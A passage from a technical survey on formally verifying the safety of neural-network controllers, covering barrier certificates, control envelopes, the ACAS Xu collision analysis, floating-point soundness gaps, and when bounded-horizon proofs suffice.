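Verification took at most 15 seconds with two state variables, but 22 and 101 minutes with three. The plants also differ in other ways, so the extra variable may not explain the whole increase.

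In all five examples, the unsafe states form a closed shell around the permitted ones, so a trajectory can't leave the region that iSAT3 checked without first entering an unsafe state. This rules out the kind of gap found in the k-inductive example by Wooding and colleagues.

A safety proof doesn't show that a controller does its job well. In simulation, the first verified car stayed within five units of the line but kept a large distance from it. The car followed the line closely only after Zhao and colleagues added penalties to encourage settling at the target.

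*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* describes a tool, UniQQ, that trains a certificate for an already trained controller. The certificate must meet its conditions for every reading that sensor noise could produce. The tests covered four standard discrete-time control problems, and k-inductive conditions cut the verification effort by 25% on average.

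### Reusing a proof about another controller

Teuber and colleagues avoid searching for a certificate. They start from a control envelope already proved safe in differential dynamic logic. A control envelope is a rule that permits a set of actions in each state. They then show that the network always chooses a permitted action.

The car approaching a stop line illustrates the method. From speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, so it can stop in time as long as its distance s from the line is at least that. Every 0.1 seconds it chooses an acceleration a. An action is permitted if the car will still be able to stop afterwards, which, for a car that keeps moving throughout the 0.1 seconds, means that

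s ≥ 0.1v + 0.005a + (v + 0.1a)²/10

The proof for unlimited time has two parts:

- The envelope. From any state with s ≥ v²/10, every permitted action keeps the car behind the line for the next 0.1 seconds and leads to another state with s ≥ v²/10. This part doesn't mention the network.
- The network. For every s and v with s ≥ v²/10, the acceleration that the network outputs is permitted. This part concerns a single evaluation of the network and involves no differential equation.

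Together they form an induction step, so the car stays behind the line forever. Teuber and colleagues test the inequality in advance for all states, so the car doesn't need a run-time switch to test it for each state while driving. Sirman and colleagues divided the work in the same way for their vancomycin controller.

In their general theorem, the envelope's invariant replaces s ≥ v²/10. The ModelPlex tool derives a formula for the permitted actions from the envelope. If a verifier finds no input that satisfies the invariant but makes the network's output violate this formula, the envelope's safety guarantee also applies to the network. In their cruise-control model, the controller runs at least once every T seconds, so the proof applies to a digital controller.

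Even in this simple example, the inequality contains v² and the product of v and a, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a tool, N³V, that encloses each nonlinear condition between linear ones and passes the result to an existing verifier for ReLU networks. A reported violation may be an artefact of the approximation, so N³V rechecks it against the original formula. The recheck is manageable because the ReLU network is linear within each region where the verifier reports a violation, so the exact question has only as many unknowns as the network has inputs.

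### The aircraft results

The main case study was a set of networks from the same family as the competition benchmark. They advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, and the previous advice determines which network runs next. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLU neurons. The envelope came from an earlier proof by Jeannin and colleagues.

Teuber and colleagues considered another aircraft in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below, and 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near-collision. The pilot's own aircraft could climb or descend at up to 100 feet per second. Two of the eight networks passed:

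| Previous advice | Result | Time (hours) | Regions containing violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
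| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one failure, the pilot has been told to climb and the network then reverses the advice, leading to a near-collision six seconds later. N³V found the first violation for each unsafe network within 84 minutes. It spent the rest of the time listing all the regions where the network fails, which could help with retraining or designing a fallback.

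The two positive results exclude cases where the network outputs "clear of conflict", meaning that it gives no warning. They also cover only cases where the other aircraft flies level, and a partial search of other cases found violations for both networks. Once the advice changes, one of the six unsafe networks may take over, so these results don't show that the whole advisory system is safe.

Teuber and colleagues also tested cruise-control networks. N³V either proved each network safe or listed all its violations, taking 47 to 300 seconds. Another network steered an airship in gusty wind. It performed very well on average, but N³V proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail.

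They write that, in continuous time, earlier work on learned barrier certificates had handled only simple linear controllers. The 2018 car study is a counterexample, since its controllers had up to 1,000 nonlinear neurons, though it dealt with only two state variables and a very simple certificate.

### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

In recent work, the certificate is often a neural network too, and the verifier usually propagates linear bounds through the formula instead of using a general solver such as dReal. Propagating bounds helps, for example, when checking whether the one-neuron machine x' = x − 2 tanh(x) moves inwards from every x between 0.5 and 1.5.

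Plain interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately. Since x is at most 1.5 and tanh(x) is at least 0.46, the speed is at most 0.58. This bound doesn't rule out outward movement, so the solver has to split the interval. A bound-propagating verifier instead bounds tanh(x) from below by the straight line 0.240 + 0.443x on this interval. The speed is then at most 0.114x − 0.481, which is never above −0.31, so the machine always moves inwards. The linear bound works because it accounts for tanh(x) growing with x.

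For a larger network, the verifier repeats this layer by layer and obtains a linear bound on the whole expression. If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the region. Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier of this kind, can process tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, compared this approach with dReal on identical tanh networks. Their six plants have two to four state variables, and each network represents a barrier function:

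| Neurons in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Bound propagation (s) | dReal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 | Not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 | Not applicable |

Bound propagation was more than 300 times faster than dReal in the two cases that dReal finished. This is partly because bound propagation can use a graphics processor, although the one used in the comparison was an ordinary consumer card with 6 GB of memory.

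Here dReal needed ten minutes or more for 128 neurons, although it had handled 1,000 in the car study. The networks have similar numbers of weights and biases, about 4,400 for two layers of 64 with two inputs and 4,001 for the largest car network. But the car network had only one hidden layer, and its certificate was a quadratic function. In the newer tests, the certificate has two or more hidden layers and its gradient also appears in the formula, which probably makes the intervals much looser.

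None of these six plants contains a neural controller. When a plant has a control input, the barrier function proves only that some allowed command would keep it safe. A proof that a particular learned controller is safe must use a formula that contains that controller's output.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, did include the controller. They trained it together with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls along trajectories. The states with V ≤ c form an inductive invariant, as long as trajectories can't leave the checked region. If this set contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones, V − c serves as a barrier certificate. On the systems they could verify, α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal.

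A trained V is rarely exactly zero at the target, so the condition that V must fall usually fails very close to it. The 2025 method therefore excludes a small set V ≤ c₁ around the target and checks the condition only between c₁ and a larger level c₂. This doesn't weaken a safety proof, because V falls at the edge of the excluded set and a trajectory that enters the set can't leave it. However, the proof now shows only that the machine gets close to the target, not that it settles exactly there.

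Another way to deal with the target is to allow a small tolerance, but this can undermine a proof for unlimited time. The introductory example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues lets V rise by less than a small ε at each step, a condition they describe as simplified. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and ten steps a second, V could still rise by almost 1 in 28 hours. Their code uses a stricter condition, that the next value of V is below 0.9V + 10⁻⁶. If c is at least 10⁻⁵, this prevents V from slowly rising past c, because whenever V ≤ c, the next value is below c.

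*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removed the separate verification step. Zhao and colleagues had computed the penalty at individual points, so a penalty of zero did not rule out violations between them. Kranzlmüller and colleagues compute it over whole sets of states, using bounds that cover every state in each set, so the certificate is valid when the penalty reaches zero. They report that the method scales well with the number of state variables.

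### What the proofs depend on

Each of these proofs applies to only part of the state space, and that part can be small. For the cart and pole, Li and colleagues obtained a region of attraction that filled less than 1% of the domain they trained on.

The number of state variables remains the main obstacle. A verifier that has to divide each variable's range into 50 pieces needs 2,500 boxes for two variables, 6.25 million for four, and about 10¹⁷ for ten. Adaptive splitting helps because it divides only the regions where the answer is close, but the hardest case in the comparison with dReal still took three million regions.

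Monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step, are an important exception. Alavi and colleagues used this property to certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Suppose every queue of cars in a road network has a lower and an upper limit. The state with every queue at its upper limit leads to the largest possible queues at the next step. If the certificate B also grows with every queue, a single simulator run from that state gives an upper bound on B at the next step for every state within the limits. Under mild assumptions, the number of runs needed grows only in proportion to the number of state variables.

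Increasing any variable of an unsafe state must also leave it unsafe. The method suits queues that must not get too long. It doesn't suit the steered car, because a good controller reduces the heading angle when the car is farther from the line, which breaks monotonicity. Any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, so the method may apply more widely, but it applies directly to a learned controller only if the closed loop is monotone.

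Alavi and colleagues need a simulator that matches the plant and must know in advance that the plant is monotone, but they don't need its equations. The other proofs need explicit equations or reliable bounds on them. A certificate can stop being valid when the real machine changes. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) starts with a trained controller and a neural barrier certificate validated in a nominal environment, and repairs the certificate after conditions change.

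Finally, someone has to supply the certificate or a way of finding it. Tuncali and colleagues chose a quadratic template, and Zhao and colleagues had to adjust the margins in their training penalties until the solver accepted the result. Teuber and colleagues could skip the search only because other researchers had already worked out a safe envelope and its invariant. The controller itself also has to be safe, and Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to further case studies is the shortage of neural controllers that are safe for unlimited time.

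## How have bounded results been overstated, and when is a bound enough?

Papers on bounded checks usually state the limits somewhere. Results can still be overstated when a definition, title or citation leaves the limits out, because other people often repeat only that part.

### "Safe" with and without its bound

In 2014, Gao and colleagues called the favourable verdict "safe (bounded)" and explained that it rules out a violation "within a bounded period of time" and a bounded number of mode changes. A year later, the same four people published the tool paper (Kong et al.), in which they define "safe" as "H cannot reach unsafe", where H is the hybrid automaton. They add that after this answer "we know for certain that H does not reach the unsafe region".

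The dReach paper calls dReach a bounded tool in its first sentence and lists a maximum number of jumps among the tool's inputs. Its remark about certainty is mainly about delta, which plays no part in a "safe" answer. But its definition of "safe" is false as written. If dReach checks the slow-escape machine, x' = x² + 0.0001, with a limit of 300 seconds, it must answer "safe", even though the machine reaches an unsafe state about 12 seconds after the limit.

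The dReal website gives the definition correctly, including the condition "in n steps within time T". Two sentences later, it repeats the remark about knowing for certain but omits n and T. Gao and colleagues also write more loosely in their introduction that dReach "successfully verified safety properties of various nonlinear models". The deepest "safe" result in their experiments covers 11 jumps.

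Later papers also dropped the bound from the theorem. Gao and colleagues proved delta-decidability for at most k jumps and at most M units of time in each mode. Verisig, by Ivanov and colleagues, cites this result as showing that "reachability is δ-decidable for hybrid systems" with suitable dynamics, without mentioning a bound. The omission does little harm there, because Verisig applies the theorem to a single evaluation of a network, which takes a fixed number of jumps. Ivanov and colleagues' later racing-car paper repeats the claim in a passage about tracing a machine's states over time, where the bound matters.

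### A problem stated for all time

Ivanov and colleagues pose the problem, which they call Problem 2, of verifying a property of the closed loop for "∀t ≥ 0", meaning at every future time. They write that their translation of the network "also presents a solution to Problem 2" because existing tools can analyse the translated network together with the plant. In their experiments, however, Flow* analysed Mountain Car for at most 112 steps and the quadrotor for 30, and the paper has no invariant or other argument that covers later times.

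According to the caption of the quadrotor figure, the aircraft "will not deviate from its plan by more than 0.32m". The caption gives the starting states but no time limit. The number of steps, 30, appears in a remark about running time. A reader who copied only the caption would therefore be claiming that the 0.32m limit holds indefinitely.

The paper is clearer about its initial states. Ivanov and colleagues say they want to verify Mountain Car from "any initial condition", and their results table shows the starting interval where the proof failed.

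### Good advice and colliding aircraft

Proofs about the network alone can also mislead. ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its advice originally came from a very large table, which researchers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into a set of neural networks. Many groups have since used these networks to test verifiers.

A typical property requires the network to order a turn "if the intruder is directly ahead and is moving towards the ownship". A proof of this property covers one evaluation of one network. It doesn't show that the turn comes early enough, or that the advice a few seconds later won't undo it. The property doesn't mention collisions, so it is a mistake to infer from the proof that there won't be any.

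Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop instead. The system has 45 networks and picks one each second, depending on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The chosen network advises either no turn or a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Bak and Tran generously assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. They counted a state as unsafe if the aircraft had no vertical separation and were within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

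They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide the unsafe states into 1,267,200 small sets.
2. For each set, compute the states one second earlier from which the aircraft could have arrived there.
3. Round those states to a grid and run the networks on the grid points. Keep only the states where a network gives the advice that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, or until no earlier states remain.

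Whenever this search found a starting state, Bak and Tran replayed it on the original networks, without rounding. They usually had a real collision in less than a minute. Their paper describes four in detail:

| What happened | Own speed (ft/s) | Other aircraft's speed (ft/s) | Time to collision (s) | Separation after 20 s (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The turn began as soon as the other aircraft came in range, but was not enough | 140 | 1,113 | 58 | 39,165 |
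| The aircraft had cleared the other's path, and the advice turned it back | 114 | 1,100 | 61 | 41,730 |
| The system kept advising a right turn in the final seconds | 964 | 1,198 | 75 | 32,263 |
| The advice changed from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision | 111 | 390 | 159 | 51,679 |

A bounded check of the closed loop could have missed all four. In the 2026 competition, no tool proved that a requirement held for more than 20 seconds across a full initial set. After 20 seconds, each of these pairs of aircraft was still at least six miles apart.

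Random testing would also have missed most of the danger. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations under the same assumptions. On average, they found about 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft flew at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the aircraft started with vertical separation.

They did prove safety for one restricted setting, in which the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The backward search ran out of earlier states in all 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes. This proof has no time limit, because if no chain of earlier states leads from a collision back to a permitted start, no trajectory from a permitted start can ever reach one.

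Bak and Tran state other limits of the proof. It applies to a system that rounds its inputs to the grid, and they warn that the original system may still be unsafe. It also tests for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between tests. Bak and Tran say their method could be extended to continuous time. The rounding is easier to deal with, because an aircraft could round its inputs this way before running the networks.

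### From the model to the machine

Ivanov and colleagues verified a model of a racing car over seven seconds and one right-angled turn, though the title of their 2019 paper includes the words "Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car". The modelled car starts within a range 20 cm wide, drives at constant throttle and receives correct laser distances. It must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls.

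They also tested the real car, and report that in conditions similar to the model "verification is strongly correlated with safe behavior". Their own results support this less well than it sounds. They drove the car ten times with each of the twelve controllers that used 21 laser rays, first with the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and then without. Adding up the runs by verification result gives:

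| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

With the surfaces covered, both groups were safe in about 90% of runs. This is consistent with the proofs, since a controller without a proof may still be safe. But in the setting closest to the model, a successful proof did not predict which controllers would crash less.

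In the unmodified hallway, one verified controller crashed in all ten runs and another in eight. They crashed because laser rays reflected off a surface and made a wall seem to disappear. When Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulation by removing five rays near the turn, the controller that had crashed every time was safe in only 24% of simulated runs. The researchers tried to train a controller that could cope with such faults but failed.

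The network itself can also differ from its model. Verification researchers call a tool "sound" if every property it reports as true is true. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers are sound for the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer runs the network with rounded numbers.

Suppose part of a network adds 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³. The exact sum is 1. Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot store 2⁵³ + 1, so a computer that adds the numbers in this order can round the intermediate result to 2⁵³ and return 0. A verifier that cancels the two large numbers first has no rounding error and can prove that the result is exactly 1, while the deployed network, adding in the original order, returns 0.

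Szász and colleagues built image classifiers, or similar networks, that behave normally in exact arithmetic but change their answers when the order or precision of the operations reveals a particular computing environment. None of the verifiers they tested gave correct bounds for the deployed versions. Jia and Rinard (2020) had earlier found inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims about an ordinary pretrained network (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*).

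How much this matters for a controller depends on the margin in the proof. The sampled one-neuron machine returns from x = 1 to 0.945 within one period of 0.1 time units. A constant error e in the command shifts that position by about 0.105e, so the proof still holds for any error up to about 0.5, and ordinary rounding errors are millions of times smaller than that. The law x' = x² has no such margin, because any constant positive error in its command, however small, eventually makes the machine fail.

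Small embedded computers often use fixed-point numbers, which can be much coarser than floating-point numbers. *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* notes that current reachability analysis assumes real-valued arithmetic and does not account for this loss of precision. Proofs without a time limit also leave it out. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, propose a way to make such proofs account for finite precision in sensing, computation and actuation.

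Even two models of the same car can differ. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that their formal model of a highway car never collides with cars ahead or behind in a single lane, however long the trip. When they applied the model to a neural controller, they found that the specification they had received did not match the accompanying simulator. They tried to repair the mismatch but still found numerous counterexamples.

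### Is a fixed horizon ever enough?

In 2024, Teuber and colleagues criticised closed-loop tools with a fixed time horizon, writing that these tools "cannot guarantee infinite-time horizon safety". They argued that a guarantee lasting seconds is often not enough in practice when a machine runs for minutes or hours.

This is correct about what the tools report directly. A user can still try to turn a bounded check into an induction step by showing that every trajectory from some set S returns to S. Teuber and colleagues also object to this, at least when S is the whole region from which the controller could still keep the machine safe. A car at the edge of that region has no room for error. Because the tools overestimate where the car can go, they must either exclude some safe states or tolerate actions that take the car out of the region. A smaller S can avoid the problem if trajectories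 return to it with a margin, as those of the one-neuron machine do.

There is also a simpler reply, which is that some tasks end. If a robot arm has to move one box and then switches off, nobody needs to know what its controller would do an hour later. A bounded result is complete for such a task if, for every permitted start,

- the task ends within the bound, and
- the machine is never unsafe before it ends.

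If a task has a fixed length, a clock guarantees the first condition. If it ends when the machine reaches a goal, someone has to prove that the machine always gets there in time. Otherwise, the check cuts off the trajectories that take longest.

In dReach, a modeller could add a "finished" mode that the machine enters at the goal and cannot leave, then check whether the machine can still be in a working mode after k jumps. If the result is unsat, and the mode invariants force the working modes to keep jumping, the task always ends by the k-th jump. The usual check at every depth from 0 to k then covers the whole task. The declared ranges need particular care because the search drops any trajectory that leaves them, so that trajectory looks as if it has finished.

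### Mountain Car

A bounded proof is enough for Mountain Car from most of its starting positions. The task ends when the car reaches its goal, and Ivanov and colleagues proved that it does so within 112 steps from every start between −0.59 and −0.4, so their finite horizon covers the whole task. They didn't need a separate proof of arrival, because they proved a total reward of at least 90, which the car can't get without the 100 it receives only at the goal.

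The proof of arrival also makes the check much shorter. A training episode runs until the car reaches the goal or 1,000 steps have passed, so a user who didn't know when the car arrives would have to check all 1,000 steps.

The car missed the required reward from at least one of the remaining starts, between −0.6 and −0.59, so the full claim that the controller succeeds from every permitted start is false.

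The result also depends on how the end of the task is defined. In the benchmark, the episode ends when the car reaches the goal, and the next one begins with the car at rest in the valley. A real car would still be moving at the top of the hill and would have to stop. If stopping is part of the task, the proof ends too early, and the model would need to include braking.

### Keeping a car in its lane

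Lane keeping has no goal that ends the task, so the controller has to work for the whole trip. At ten decisions a second, it makes 36,000 in an hour. A check covering that many steps would be complete for one-hour trips, but it is far longer than any that current tools have been used for.

The racing car faces a similar problem, since it has to stay between two walls. In the seven seconds checked, it rounds one corner and gets roughly to the middle of the next hallway. The proof doesn't apply to the next corner, even though the track is effectively a square and that corner looks the same, because the car begins the second stretch at top speed. In the check, it started more slowly and reached top speed on the way to the first corner.

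A second check could start from a set S of positions, headings and speeds that contains every state in which the first check ends. If every trajectory from S rounds a corner safely and returns to S in the next hallway, the car is safe for any number of laps. Ivanov and colleagues suggest something similar as future work, using the regular structure of the track to avoid checking long runs.

A manufacturer could instead make the task end, for example by having the lane keeper hand control back to the driver after 20 seconds. A 20-second proof would then cover each use, as long as the driver always switches the system on in a state that the proof allows. A proof for starts within one unit of the line, for example, doesn't cover switching on at two units. If the system restarts itself without the driver, each run begins where the last one stopped, so the manufacturer again needs a set of states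 to which the car always returns.

A bounded result alone is not enough for lane keeping. Tuncali and colleagues give the kind of proof the task requires for their steering networks, but only for a straight path.

Aircraft encounters fall in between because they end, but not after a known time. One of the ACAS Xu collisions took 159 seconds to develop. A user who wants to rely on the end of an encounter has to prove how long an encounter can last, or search backwards from the collisions as Bak and Tran did.

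### A bounded result stated in full

For a task that ends, a correct statement can be quite short. The Mountain Car result could read:

> In the discrete-time model of Mountain Car, with the trained network evaluated in exact arithmetic, every run that starts at rest between −0.59 and −0.4 reaches the goal within 112 steps and earns a reward of at least 90.

For a controller that keeps running, the statement of a dReach result should name the model, the initial states, the declared ranges, the unsafe states and both parts of the (k, M)-bound. It should also give the total time covered, since readers can't easily work that out from k and M. Delta is useful to anyone who wants to repeat the run, but it doesn't limit a "safe" answer. The accompanying report should confirm that the solver returned unsat at every depth from 0 to k and that the model passed a test for emptiness.

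The sampled one-neuron machine can serve as an example, with c as the time since the controller last ran. The barrier certificate already proves this machine safe for all time, so the following bounded statement about it is true:

> The model is x' = x + u, with no disturbances. The controller sets u = −2 tanh(x) in exact arithmetic every 0.1 time units and holds it constant until the next update. No trajectory that starts with |x| ≤ 0.5 just after the controller has run, and stays within the declared ranges |x| ≤ 2, |u| ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ c ≤ 0.1, reaches |x| ≥ 1.5 within 50 jumps and at most 0.1 time units in each mode. Together, these limits cover the first 5.1 time units of operation.
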